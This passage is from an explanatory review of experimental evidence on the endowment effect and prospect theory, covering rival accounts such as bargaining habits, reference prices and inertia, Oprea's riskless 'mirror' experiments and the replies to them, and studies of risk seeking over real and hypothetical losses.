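| Buyer's highest price | $4.00 | $1.78 |
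| Owner's highest payment to keep the mug | $9.00 | $4.00 |
| Owner's lowest selling price | $9.00 | $9.00 |

In both columns, owners should be willing to pay 2.25 times as much to keep the mug as buyers would pay to get it. If the gap comes from bargaining habits, the two amounts should be the same, because someone paying to keep a mug has the same reason to name a low price as someone buying one.

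The payments to keep the pen were similar to the buying prices, and both were well below the selling prices. Smitizsky and colleagues therefore found no evidence of loss aversion for the pen and interpreted the results as support for the bargaining explanation.

A defender of loss aversion can answer that these owners no longer felt like owners. We don't normally have to pay for things we already own, so a demand for payment may have suggested that the pen had only been on loan. Others may have believed they owned it and named a low price in protest. The experimenters had tried to create the same sense of ownership in these people as in those who later sold their pens. But an offer to buy someone's pen confirms that it belongs to them, while a demand for payment casts doubt on it. The experiment is still strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which receiving an object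 immediately and firmly shifts the reference point.

Bargaining habits cannot explain why most of Knetsch's students kept their mug or chocolate bar when offered the other in exchange, because nobody in that experiment named a price.

### Avoiding a bad deal

Someone who would not pay $6 for a mug may still be unwilling to sell it for $4 if the shop charges $6. *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect* (Weaver and Frederick, 2012) attributes much of the price gap to this reluctance to accept bad terms. People compare a proposed price with a reference price, which is usually the market price. Most people value a randomly chosen product at less than its shop price, so selling at their own valuation looks like a bad deal, while buying at that valuation does not.

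Let v be what the good is worth to a person, r the reference price, and α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a bad deal bothers them. In Weaver and Frederick's model:

- If r is above v, the selling price is αr + (1 − α)v and the buying price is v.
- If r is below v, the selling price is v and the buying price is αr + (1 − α)v.

For example, suppose a mug is worth $4 to someone whose α is ½. With a reference price of $6, this person would sell for $5 and buy for $4. With a reference price of $2, the selling price would be $4 and the buying price $3. The two prices are equal only if the reference price is also $4. The gap should therefore be wide when the reference price is very high or very low, and narrow in between.

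Weaver and Frederick acknowledge that this is also a form of loss aversion, because people dislike doing worse than the reference price more than they like doing better. But the loss is on the deal, and owners need not feel any special pain at parting with the object.

They tested the model by varying the reference price in real transactions. In one experiment, they truthfully told some people that a local cinema sold a box of candy for $4, and others that a nearby Target sold it for $1.49. In another, they put different price stickers on mechanical pencils. In a third, they used a lottery ticket with a one-in-three chance of paying $2.50, and reminded people of either the top prize, the average payout or the chance of winning nothing.

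| Item | Reference price or reminder | Average selling price | Average buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | $4.00 | $2.88 | $1.54 |
| Candy | $1.49 | $1.58 | $1.20 |
| Pencil | $2.29 | $1.51 | $0.68 |
| Pencil | $0.79 | $0.82 | $0.92 |
| Lottery ticket | Could win $2.50 | $1.45 | $0.84 |
| Lottery ticket | Pays $0.83 on average | $0.87 | $0.82 |
| Lottery ticket | Two-in-three chance of nothing | $0.91 | $0.44 |

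Lowering the reference price for candy and pencils narrowed the gap enough that it was no longer statistically significant, mainly because sellers asked for less. A dislike of losing the candy does not easily explain this. If the lower reference price had made the candy seem less desirable, the buying price should have fallen by a similar proportion, but it fell by 22% while the selling price fell by 45%.

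As predicted, the lottery results show a gap at both extremes and almost none in the middle. But they are less convincing, because a reminder about winning nothing may make the ticket seem worse without bringing any particular price to mind. When Weaver and Frederick suggested a middling reference price for a hypothetical ticket with a one-in-three chance of winning $250, sellers still asked for twice what buyers offered.

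Their experiment with two gourmet chocolate bars is stronger evidence against loss aversion. Both bars had a $7.50 price tag, but one was milk chocolate with coconut and the other was dark chocolate with chili, which most people liked less. Forty students offered an average of $3.59 for the coconut bar and $2.75 for the chili bar. With a λ of 2.25 and no loss aversion for money, that 84-cent difference should have made the selling price of the coconut bar $1.89 higher than that of the chili bar. But the students asked almost the same for both, $5.18 for the coconut bar and $5.28 for the chili bar. The result makes sense if sellers were thinking mostly about the price tag.

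Weaver and Frederick also applied their theory to trades without money. They gave people a pack of highlighters or a set of cable straps, then offered to swap it for the other. When price labels showed the actual prices, about $4, 93% of people who started with highlighters ended up with them, compared with 56% of those who started with straps. When the labels showed prices of about $1, these shares were 76% and 72%. The labels mattered, but the theory's explanation is less natural here because the two items had similar prices on their labels, and it is not obvious why swapping one $4 item for another would feel like a bad deal.

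People's own explanations support the theory. Data Colada's *A Test of Weaver & Frederick's (2012) Account of the Endowment Effect* (2015) describes a hypothetical experiment that set the shop price of a pen at 50%, 100% or 200% of each person's buying price. People whose selling price exceeded their buying price then chose reasons from a list. Of these people, 82.5% chose at least one reason about avoiding a bad deal, while 18.8% chose one about disliking the loss of the pen. People do not always know why they set a price, but this difference is large.

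The theory also explains some cases that defenders of loss aversion have to treat as exceptions. A $5 token is worth $5 to everyone and has a reference price of $5, so there should be no gap. Shopkeepers sell stock at or above the usual price, so they have no bad deal to avoid.

Critics of Weaver and Frederick's theory can point to an experiment by Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein. People who had owned a mug for 20 minutes wanted more for it than people who had just received one, and people whose mugs the experimenters had taken away offered more to get them back. How long someone has owned a mug should not affect its market price. Weaver and Frederick accepted that the pain of losing something explains these results better than their theory does, and suggested that their theory should supplement loss aversion instead of replacing it.

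Ziv Carmon and Dan Ariely found that increasing the stated face value of a basketball ticket from $15 to $45 raised buying prices from about $65 to $95, while selling prices stayed at about $175. Weaver and Frederick count this as support for their theory because a reference price below a person's valuation should affect only buyers. But their model then implies that sellers should ask for no more than the ticket is worth to them, and it is hard to see why that would be $175. The sellers may have been thinking of a higher resale price. If so, researchers need to know which reference price each person has in mind before they can test the theory.

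Achtypi and colleagues measured these beliefs directly. In their water bottle experiment, people estimated bottle prices at nine points in the market, from the cheapest to the most expensive, and the most accurate won cash prizes. Owners and non-owners gave similar estimates. In a second experiment, people also judged a product's quality, which determined their appropriate price. If someone thought the product was better than 80% of similar products, their appropriate price was at the 80% point of the price range they had described. Sellers asked for about their appropriate price, while buyers offered much less.

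Owning the product did not affect how good people thought it was or what price they thought appropriate. This is evidence against the idea that owners overrate their possessions, but not against loss aversion, which only requires that giving something up hurts. However, the pain of giving up the product would not by itself explain why selling prices came so close to what people thought it should cost. Achtypi and colleagues think that sellers try to name a fair market price, whereas buyers name a price low enough to be a good deal for something they may not particularly want.

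### Keeping things by default

People may also refuse to trade because they have no clear preference and therefore no reason to act. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that people keep what they have unless something motivates them to change. This matters because most people can't say exactly what a mug is worth to them. If they could, inertia would rarely affect prices, since adding a penny to one side would break any tie. Someone might clearly prefer the mug to $2 and prefer $8 to the mug, but have no clear preference between the mug and any amount from $3 to $7. This person has no reason to pay more than about $3 for the mug or, if they already own it, to sell it for less than about $7. This creates a wide gap between selling and buying prices even though losses and gains count equally.

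Gal looked for a case in which people would prefer to keep what they had even though giving it up wouldn't feel like a loss. He asked 110 students to imagine that they owned a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and could swap it for one minted in the other city with almost no effort. More than 85% said they would keep their coin. Loss aversion can't easily explain this result, because Kahneman had said that it should not apply when people exchange practically identical things.

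The coin experiment shows that people keep what they have when they would gain nothing by trading, which few would dispute. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, objects that even a tiny effort is a reason not to swap one quarter for another, and notes that people did trade identical goods when they were paid a nickel. A nickel would not settle a choice between a mug and a chocolate bar if people are very unsure which they prefer. The explanation therefore depends on how unsure people are, which the coin experiment does not measure.

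Richard Dubourg, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes tried to measure this vagueness. They asked people for the largest amount they would definitely pay and the smallest amount they would definitely not pay, and asked similar questions about selling. If vagueness caused the gap, the ranges of possible buying and selling prices should have overlapped, but the whole buying range tended to be well below the whole selling range. Gal replied that they had not measured vagueness in the right way, because his argument concerns a lack of preference between two options, not uncertainty about a price. Even so, the result suggests that people are more certain about their buying and selling prices than inertia would imply.

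Gal and Derek Rucker produced better evidence in 2018 by removing the option of doing nothing. Some of their hypothetical questions asked how much people would pay to repair a phone they owned or to obtain a repaired one, and how far they would drive to recover a forgotten notebook or to get a new one. People were willing to give up about as much to keep something as to obtain it. Collins points out that nobody in these studies really owned or lost anything.

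An experiment by Gal and Rucker with pens and chocolate bars avoids that problem. When people were given one item and asked whether they would like to exchange it for the other, most showed the usual reluctance. When people were told to choose between keeping their item and swapping it, about the same proportion chose the pen whichever item they had started with. People owned the same objects in both versions, so a general dislike of giving up possessions should have affected both.

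Defenders of loss aversion can say that the second question changed the reference point by making people think of the two items as options instead of one as theirs. Collins considers this possible but complains that such explanations are too easy to invent after the fact. The complaint is fair, although the theory has always allowed wording to affect the reference point.

The mug experiments with sellers and choosers are stronger evidence against inertia. Sellers had to mark an answer for every price on the list, so they could not keep their mugs by doing nothing, yet they still wanted about twice as much as choosers. Franciosi and colleagues also still found an endowment effect in Arizona when they described every decision as a choice. Gal could answer that sellers still thought of keeping the mug as leaving things as they were. But then inertia, like loss aversion, depends on what people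 regard as their starting point, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart.

### Cases where the explanations disagree

The next table compares what each explanation implies in four situations. For the first two, it assumes that the shop price is higher than what the good is worth to the person, as it usually is for mugs and pens.

| Explanation | A chooser's price for a mug | What owners pay to keep a good | Gap when the market price equals the person's valuation | Active choice between one's own item and another |
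|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion for the good | Below the selling price, and equal to or above the buying price | λ times the buying price | Remains | People favour their own item |
| Misunderstanding | Probably between the two prices | About the buying price | Remains | No effect of ownership |
| Bargaining habits | Between the two prices | About the buying price | May narrow | No effect of ownership |
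| Avoiding a bad deal | About the buying price | About the buying price | Disappears | People favour their own item if prices are high |
| Inertia | Between the two prices | About the buying price | Narrows only if the market price makes preferences clearer | No effect of ownership |
| What experiments found | Near the buying price in one sample, clearly above it in two | About the buying price | Small or absent for candy and pencils | No clear effect of ownership |

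Choosers' prices fell between those of sellers and buyers. This is weaker evidence for loss aversion than Kahneman and colleagues hoped, because it also fits bargaining habits and inertia. The results count against only the simplest form of the bad-deal account, because choosers' prices were well above buyers' prices in two of the three samples. For that account to hold, the buyers in those samples must have had some other reason to keep their prices low.

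The pay-to-keep results are a bigger problem for loss aversion, but all four alternatives predict them, so they don't show that bargaining habits are the right explanation. Smitizsky and colleagues' owners might have bid low from habit, or they might have had no clear preference between the pen and the money. Combining their method with Weaver and Frederick's price stickers could help distinguish the explanations. If owners paid less to keep a pen when its sticker showed a price below what they thought it was worth, they would probably be trying to avoid a bad deal, since neither habit nor inertia would make them care about the sticker.

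## The view that risk attitudes are errors in valuing complex options

Confusion might also explain people's attitudes to gambles. Valuing even a simple gamble takes some effort, and people may make a rough guess instead. Oprea (2024) argued in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that such shortcuts produce much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes. By complexity he meant the effort or difficulty of working out what an option is worth.

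If people value gambles oddly only because of how they feel about risk, they should correctly value a guaranteed payment, even one that looks like a gamble. If they misjudge the guaranteed payment in the same way, their feelings about risk can't be the only cause.

### Boxes of money

Oprea showed people sets of 100 boxes, each containing some amount of money. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 contained nothing. The same set could pay out under either of two rules:

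- **Lottery:** one box opens at random and the person receives its contents. This is a 90% chance of $25.
- **Deterministic mirror:** all 100 boxes open, and the person receives the total divided by 100. The total is 90 × $25 = $2,250, so the payment is $22.50 for certain.

Someone who values the lottery at $20 may simply dislike risk, but valuing the mirror at $20 is a mistake, because it means accepting $21 in place of $22.50.

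Oprea inferred these values from a list of choices, as Tversky and Kahneman did in 1992. In each row, people chose between the set of boxes and a plain sum of money, which rose by $1 from row to row. They valued ten sets this way, with $25 to gain or lose in 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 of the boxes.

Two further tasks measured loss aversion. Half the boxes contained a loss ($10 in one task, $15 in the other), the other half contained a gain, and people showed how large the gain had to be before they preferred the boxes to nothing. In the mirror version, a loss of $10 and a gain of $16 pay (16 − 10)/2 = $3 for certain. Someone who required a gain of $18 would be refusing that $3. The refusal looks like loss aversion with a λ of 1.8, although accepting carried no risk of a loss.

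The main experiment had 184 online participants. Each valued all the lotteries and all the mirrors in random order, without knowing at the start that a second payment rule would follow. They earned $6 for taking part, and one in five also received the outcome of a randomly selected choice. Any losses came out of money Oprea had provided, such as $30 for the sets with only losses.

### The same pattern without risk

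Both the lotteries and the mirrors produced the usual fourfold pattern, which Oprea calculated was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, where λ was between 1.5 and 2. In all 12 tasks, the median difference between a person's answers for the lottery and for its mirror was zero.

People who departed from expected value in the direction of prospect theory for lotteries also tended to do so for mirrors, with a correlation of .62. Oprea took this as a sign that the same mental process was at work in both. He also sorted people by where they showed the pattern:

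| Where a person showed the pattern | Share of people |
|---|---|
| In mirrors, and no more strongly in lotteries | 59% |
| In mirrors, and more strongly in lotteries | 22% |
| Only in lotteries | 14% |

If the pattern came purely from attitudes to risk, everyone who showed it would be in the last row.

The results barely changed when Oprea used four boxes instead of 100, so hard arithmetic does not seem to be the problem. He suggests that many people decide at the outset to estimate a value casually rather than work it out carefully. The pattern was stronger among people who answered quickly, gave different answers when a task was repeated, or did badly on a short reasoning test.

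The match between mirrors and lotteries was weaker when Oprea tested 113 students and multiplied the payments by five. Their fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and their loss aversion was only 54% as strong. Oprea claimed that the values people put on lotteries are an unreliable guide to their real attitudes to risk and loss, not that they have no such attitudes.

### How a rough guess can resemble prospect theory

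One simple shortcut is to play safe by naming a value near the middle of the possible range. Suppose people move a quarter of the way from the correct value of each mirror towards the middle, which is $12.50 for gains and −$12.50 for losses.

| Boxes containing money | Correct value | Value named | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with a gain of $25 | $2.50 | $5.00 | Risk seeking |
| 90 with a gain of $25 | $22.50 | $20.00 | Risk aversion |
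| 10 with a loss of $25 | −$2.50 | −$5.00 | Risk aversion |
| 90 with a loss of $25 | −$22.50 | −$20.00 | Risk seeking |

This reproduces the whole fourfold pattern, even though these people have no attitude to risk and face no risk. Pure carelessness would have a similar effect, because when the correct value is $2.50 and the answer has to lie between $0 and $25, there is much more room to err upwards than downwards.

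Oprea lists several theories of this type. In some, people are unsure of their estimate and adjust it towards what they expected beforehand. In others, they pay most attention to whatever stands out. He did not design his experiment to decide between these theories.

### Did people understand the mirrors?

In 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and concluded that the experiment had confused most participants. Simonsohn summarised their case on the research blog Data Colada.

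Before the lotteries, and again before the mirrors, participants answered four questions about the payment rule for that part. They considered a set of boxes in which half held $16 and the rest held nothing, and gave the chance of receiving $16, $8, $4 or nothing. Under the mirror rule, this set pays $8 for certain, so anyone who thought there was a 50% chance of $16 had mistaken the mirror for a lottery.

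About 75% of the participants made at least one error. Among those who made none, the median value of each mirror was at or close to its expected value, while the median values of the lotteries still followed prospect theory. The people who best understood the task therefore treated risky and riskless payments differently.

According to Data Colada, 21% of participants also gave answers that make no sense under any theory, valuing a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. The figure was about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who had answered every comprehension question correctly, it was 12.4%.

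Carelessness could also explain the correlation between lotteries and mirrors. Suppose that four-fifths of people value the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 correctly, at $2.50, and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The average is then $4.50, although the median is still $2.50. The careless fifth would be just as careless with the lotteries, so their answers to both would tend to be too high, and the two sets of answers would be correlated.

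Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the reanalysis depends on using medians. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the average values of the mirrors still differed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts in all ten tasks that test for it. About three-quarters of departures from expected value went in that direction, for both mirrors and lotteries. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries was also about as strong as in the full sample.

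These facts are compatible with the reanalysis because averages and medians measure different things. When people misjudge a mirror, they usually do so in the direction of prospect theory, as the average shows. But the median shows that a typical person who understood the rules did not misjudge it much, and still departed from expected value when the payment was risky. The median is more useful for deciding whether risk attitudes are merely errors.

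Oprea also objected to treating the comprehension questions as a test, since they were meant to teach. People had to answer correctly to continue but gained nothing by being right the first time, so many may have clicked without thinking. Error rates for mirrors fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Only 10% of people seemed to confuse mirrors with lotteries on every question that could reveal such confusion.

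He added that people who made more errors showed a stronger pattern in the lotteries as well as in the mirrors. Errors should predict behavior in the lotteries if they reflect a general lack of effort, but not if they only reflect people mistaking mirrors for lotteries.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Banki and colleagues call careless answers near the middle of the scale measurement error, while Oprea says they are the kind of shortcut he wanted to measure. The factual question is how common such answers were in earlier research. If the boxes confused people much more than ordinary gambles do, as the incoherent answers suggest, then shortcuts played a smaller part in the older results than the experiment implies.

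Oprea also denied claiming that lotteries and mirrors are the same. He thinks lotteries may be harder to value, since there is evidence that people reason less well about uncertain outcomes than about equivalent certain ones. If so, some of the extra departure from expected value in lotteries could be error too. This is possible, but it makes his view difficult to test with mirrors, because a pattern that appears in both lotteries and mirrors would count as error, and a pattern that appears only in lotteries might too.

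### Experiments with clearer instructions

Wu ran an experiment in which people chose between two options instead of naming a value. Here, careless answers push the results towards an even split and can't produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. According to Data Colada, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. The support for prospect theory was imperfect, since only about half of people took a 10% chance of a gain over the sure amount. An earlier experiment by Ferdinand Vieider had given the opposite result. Oprea cites it as showing that people make nearly identical choices between mirrors and between lotteries.

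*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of new experiments, with more than 4,000 participants. People chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's expected value in half of the choices and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who went by expected value would take the sure amount 50% of the time. In the riskless versions, the "gamble" paid its expected value for certain, and this amount was usually written as a formula such as .80 × $30.

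Bernheim and colleagues tried several ways to make it clearer that the task involved no risk. In one, people described what each option would pay before choosing. In another, they saw a reminder in a red box on the screen. One experiment, with 1,200 people, followed Oprea's design closely and used the same type of comprehension questions, but with bags of 100 tickets instead of boxes.

| Version of the experiment | Took the sure amount over a real gamble | Took it over the riskless version |
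|---|---|---|
| Formulas, no extra help | 76% | 64% |
| Formulas, people described the options first | 74% | 55% |
| Formulas, with reminders | 77% | 56% |
| Oprea's design, no reminders | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's design, with reminders | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's design, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

Clearer instructions removed most of the apparent risk aversion from the riskless choices and almost none from the real gambles. With Oprea's design and the reminders, people still picked the smaller payment in 27% of the riskless choices, but these errors no longer favoured the sure amount by much. Difficulty alone therefore produced errors but little apparent risk aversion.

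The last row also bears on the argument about effort. As in Oprea's experiment, about 75% of people made at least one comprehension error. If those errors reflected a general lack of effort that caused the usual attitudes to risk, people who made no errors should have been less cautious with real gambles. They were slightly more cautious, taking the sure amount 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that Oprea's own data tend to show the opposite.

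The experimenters also tested whether correcting people's answers cleared up their confusion. In the experiment where people described each option, 12% of the descriptions of riskless choices included a risk that wasn't there. People who had made errors in training were more likely to make this mistake, even after being corrected. When they imagined a risk, they took the sure amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they did not.

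A further experiment found a reason why someone might avoid a mirror, the riskless version of a gamble, without misunderstanding it. Some people who had done the calculation still preferred the option that didn't need one, as if they did not trust their own sums. When the mirror paid more than the sure amount, 93% took it if they had to calculate only the sure amount, but 84% took it if they had to calculate only the mirror. When the sure amount paid more, it made almost no difference which option they had to calculate. A mirror is uncertain to someone who isn't sure that 90 boxes of $25 come to $22.50. Such a person avoids it because they dislike uncertainty, which doesn't show that their caution with real gambles is a mistake.

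These results make it unlikely that most risk aversion for gains comes from errors in valuation. They are weaker evidence against Oprea's original claim, which was about the values people put on gambles. Choosing between two options is probably easier than finding the right row in a long list, and rough guesses may matter more in the harder task. In Oprea's data, replacing the list with a request for a single price changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. This is a reason to be cautious about exact parameters estimated with any one method, including the list of sure amounts that Tversky and Kahneman used in 1992.

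### Whether irrational behaviour refutes prospect theory

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted for the sake of argument that people value mirrors as if they were lotteries, but objected to the conclusion. Kahneman and Tversky never presented their theory as an account of rational choice, and wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also did not confine the theory to risk. They based the value function on general principles of perception, and supported its shape partly with people's responses to riskless gains and losses. Finding the same irrational pattern in riskless payments therefore supports their theory.

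Wakker attributes much of the misunderstanding to the word "preference". Economists normally use it for whatever people choose, wisely or not, while Oprea uses it only for what people would choose if they correctly followed their own interests. Under that definition, his statement that the usual patterns do not reflect true preferences is compatible with prospect theory, but readers who missed the definition took it as a refutation of the theory. Oprea largely agrees with Wakker about the theory's status, and describes his results as support for an old interpretation of it, in which the formulas summarise people's mental shortcuts.

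Wakker is right that a descriptive theory can still hold if the behavior it describes is a mistake, but the type of mistake matters. If people perceive a change from 0% to 10% as larger than one from 40% to 50%, they should do so in every experiment, and a weighting function can capture it. If they instead tend to choose near the middle of whatever list they are given, the estimated function partly describes the list. A list from $0 to $15 would then produce a different function from a list from $0 to $25, and neither function would predict what people do without a list.

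### Risk seeking for likely losses

The evidence from mirrors is thinner for losses than for gains. Oprea found apparent risk seeking in the mirrors of 75% and 90% chances of losing $25. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the median shows risk seeking only in the lotteries. This result is consistent with a real willingness to gamble on losses, but it comes from a quarter of the participants in an experiment where answers were unusually erratic. Bernheim and colleagues tested only gains, so their clearer instructions have not yet been tried on losses.

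In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known result for losses, 92% of people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. Of the two main suspected errors, careless answers can't explain such a lopsided result, but a pull towards the middle of the range can. The gamble's expected value is −3,200 and the middle of its range is −2,000. Anyone who moved their valuation more than a sixth of the way from −3,200 to −2,000 would prefer the gamble to the sure loss.

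Their problem with an imaginary bonus of 2,000 is harder to explain away. In it, 69% of people preferred an even chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 500. The gamble's expected value is in the middle of its range, so a pull towards the middle would not change how people valued it, and careless answers would split evenly between the two options. Neither the pull nor carelessness accounts for the result, though some other misunderstanding may have contributed.

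Whether this view can explain Williams's results depends on which question he asked. He probably fixed the amounts and asked for a probability. In that case, expected value and the middle of the scale would both give a .50 chance of the better outcome. His subjects required .65 to accept a gamble between −100 and 100 over a sure 0, but only .20 to accept a gamble between −200 and 0 over a sure −100. A pull towards the middle can't move answers away from .50 in either direction. If he instead described the gambles and asked for an equally good sure amount, the answers were 0 and −100. Each is exactly halfway between the gamble's two outcomes, which is what people would say if they ignored the probabilities.

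## Do people take risks to avoid losses?

Williams's subjects were much more willing to gamble when every amount in the choice was 100 lower. Researchers have since made the same comparison with other gambles, with business managers and with real money. They usually find some risk seeking for losses, but how much depends on the size and likelihood of the loss, and on whether people choose between two options or put a price on one.

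### Moving gambles below zero

In the most direct follow-up, Payne and colleagues gave 30 students pairs of three-outcome gambles, all with an expected value of zero, and then raised or lowered every outcome by $26 or $30. The amounts in this table are invented, but they change in the same way.

| | Wide gamble | Narrow gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each outcome | 40%, 20%, 40% | 30%, 40%, 30% |
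| Original outcomes | 60, 0, −60 | 20, 0, −20 |
| After adding 30 | 90, 30, −30 | 50, 30, 10 |
| After subtracting 30 | 30, −30, −90 | −10, −30, −50 |

The students chose the wide gamble only 23% of the time after the addition, when the narrow one couldn't lose, and 67% of the time after the subtraction, when the narrow one was certain to lose. Their preferences hardly moved in pairs where the change didn't make just one gamble unable to lose or certain to lose. A reference point at zero can explain why preferences moved in some pairs and not others. A loss of wealth can't easily explain it, since the students were $26 or $30 worse off in every pair.

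Payne and colleagues also asked 84 managers at European firms, about half of them vice presidents or above, to consider some of the same gambles in units of $100,000. The wide gamble's share of their choices rose from 35% to 66%. All of these choices were hypothetical.

A further experiment with 42 students raises doubts about calling this behavior risk seeking. In one pair of gambles, only the one with the smaller variance offered a chance of a gain after the subtraction. Although it was less risky by that measure, 88% of the students chose it, compared with 10% after the addition. They seem to have wanted a chance of not losing, whether or not the outcomes were more variable. Students who thought aloud in the first experiment often began by noting that one of the gambles could lead only to gains or only to losses.

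Payne and colleagues suggested that people first check how likely each option is to miss a target, such as breaking even, and weigh the amounts mainly when this check doesn't decide the choice. In Williams's second choice, the gamble had a 20% chance of breaking even and the sure loss of 100 had none. Someone who cared mostly about breaking even would gamble whatever the shape of their value curve.

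### Two changes in one

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach point out that reflecting a choice turns gains into losses and also changes the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose someone can have €80 for certain or an 80% chance of €100. The bad outcome is getting nothing, which has a 20% chance. In the reflected choice, the bad outcome is losing €100, which has an 80% chance.

The table separates the two changes. The first step switches the probabilities of the good and bad outcomes and adjusts the sure amount to match. The second step, a translation, subtracts €100 from every amount.

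| | Gamble | Sure amount | Chance of the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 80% chance of gaining €100 | Gain €80 | 20% |
| After the switch | 20% chance of gaining €100 | Gain €20 | 80% |
| After the translation | 80% chance of losing €100 | Lose €80 | 80% |

Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the same result, with a 20% chance of losing €100 as the intermediate gamble. The distinction matters because people might gamble more whenever the bad outcome is likely. Their preferences would then reverse under reflection even if they treated gains and losses alike.

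To measure each step, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach offered four groups of students real choices between a gamble and its expected value. Losses were harder to test because experimenters can't legally take participants' own money. People in such experiments usually risk cash they have just received, which seems to make them bolder, so the students who faced losses risked money they had earned in a quiz several months before.

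The next table gives the percentage who gambled.

| Amount at stake | 80% chance of a gain | 20% chance of a loss | 20% chance of a gain | 80% chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3 | 57 | 86 | 92 | 91 |
| €6 | 57 | 71 | 92 | 97 |
| €12 | 29 | 62 | 79 | 71 |
| €30 | 5 | 29 | 46 | 47 |
| €45 | 10 | 19 | 50 | 43 |
| €60 | 10 | 17 | 17 | 29 |
| €90 | 5 | 17 | 17 | 24 |
| Average | 25 | 43 | 56 | 57 |
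| Number of students | 21 | 21 | 24 | 34 |

Changing an 80% chance of a gain to an 80% chance of a loss raised the average rate of gambling from 25% to 57%. But students gambled almost as often on a 20% chance of a gain, where they had nothing to lose. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach judged the effects of turning gains into losses (the translation) and making the bad outcome likely instead of unlikely (the switch) to be about equally strong, but the averages suggest that their relative strength depends on the starting point. Turning gains into losses raised gambling by 18 percentage points when the bad outcome was unlikely and by only 1 point when it was likely.

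Williams's second gamble had an 80% chance of the bad outcome, so the last two columns are the closest comparison. When the bad outcome was likely, people in this experiment took the gamble about as readily to win money as to avoid losing it. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the reversal that Kahneman and Tversky reported may be due as much to the switched probabilities as to the change from gains to losses.

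### Larger losses and real ones

Stake size had a bigger effect than either change. With an 80% chance of a loss, 91% of students gambled when €3 was at stake, but only 24% did when €90 was at stake. The rest accepted a certain loss of €72. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach concluded that most people avoid risk when enough money is involved, for losses as well as gains.

This is hard to reconcile with the choices of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, 92% of whom chose to risk an imaginary loss of more than a month's family income. It also conflicts with the 1992 formula, in which multiplying every loss by 30 multiplies the certainty equivalent by 30 and leaves the preference unchanged.

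The same trend appears, more weakly, when the losses are imaginary. Scholten and Read review three studies by Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn. In one, people imagined choosing between a sure loss of $2, $200 or $20,000 and an 80% chance of losing a correspondingly larger amount. Most people gambled at every level, but the majority shrank as the amounts grew. When the chance was 50%, most people gambled if the losses were small but accepted the sure loss if they were large.

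Scholten and Read found a similar reversal. They asked 255 people to choose between a sure loss and an even chance of losing twice as much or nothing, with sure losses from 25 cents to $250,000. As the losses grew, the majority choice moved from the gamble to the sure loss, though not smoothly. About 31% of people gambled when the loss was small and accepted the sure loss when it was large, 7% did the opposite, and many followed no clear pattern. Only 1% avoided every gamble on gains and took every gamble on losses, as prospect theory implies for even chances. That figure understates the support for the theory, because a single stray answer among 14 disqualified someone. The 31% are a more serious problem, because the theory rules out switching from the gamble to the sure loss as losses grow.

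To fit these people into prospect theory, Scholten and Read had to assume an unusual value curve, on which doubling a large loss increases the pain by a greater proportion than doubling a small one. They also had to assume that many people overweight even a 50% chance. Both assumptions are possible, but with them the theory no longer predicts that people in general will gamble to avoid a loss.

Direct comparisons of real and hypothetical losses have given mixed results. According to Harbaugh and colleagues, Susan Laury and Charles Holt found that people took risks with hypothetical losses but were about risk neutral with real ones. Oliver (2018), in *Your money and your life*, cites an experiment by Paul Schoemaker in which people were slightly risk seeking for both real and hypothetical losses.

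Participants may not regard the money they lose in a laboratory as a loss. Someone who receives $70 and then risks losing $35 of it may just see a chance of going home with $35 or $70. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, tested this with 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students. Each made 100 choices between lotteries, and the experimenters picked one choice at random and paid out the result. In 32 of the choices, participants could lose money that the experimenters had given them, up to $500 for the MBA students.

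Most participants behaved as if they had subtracted the loss from the money provided and looked only at the net payment. Rank-dependent utility fitted best. In this model, people distort probabilities much as they do in the 1992 version of prospect theory but don't treat losses separately. Prospect theory did better when participants had earned the money they could lose.

Harrison and Swarthout called their result devastating for the direct application of prospect theory to their data. The result is awkward for the theory because Kahneman and Tversky built it on people's failure to add an imaginary bonus to the amounts in a choice. But it is less informative about losses outside the laboratory, where nobody gives people the money first. The months of delay in the Spanish experiment were meant to solve this problem, so the caution of those students at €90 is more persuasive than a similar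 result with money that participants had just received.

### Whether the same people reverse

The 1979 percentages came from separate groups, some answering about gains and others about losses, so they show that the majorities differed but not how many individuals would switch from caution to gambling. If 80% of people take a sure gain and 92% gamble on the matching loss, at least 72% must do both, because only 20% refuse the sure gain and 8% refuse the gamble. The same calculation gives at least 78% for the choice between a 90% chance of 3,000 and a 45% chance of 6,000, but only 23% and 43% for the other two choices in the earlier table of gains and losses. The majority preference can therefore reverse even if fewer than half of people change their own.

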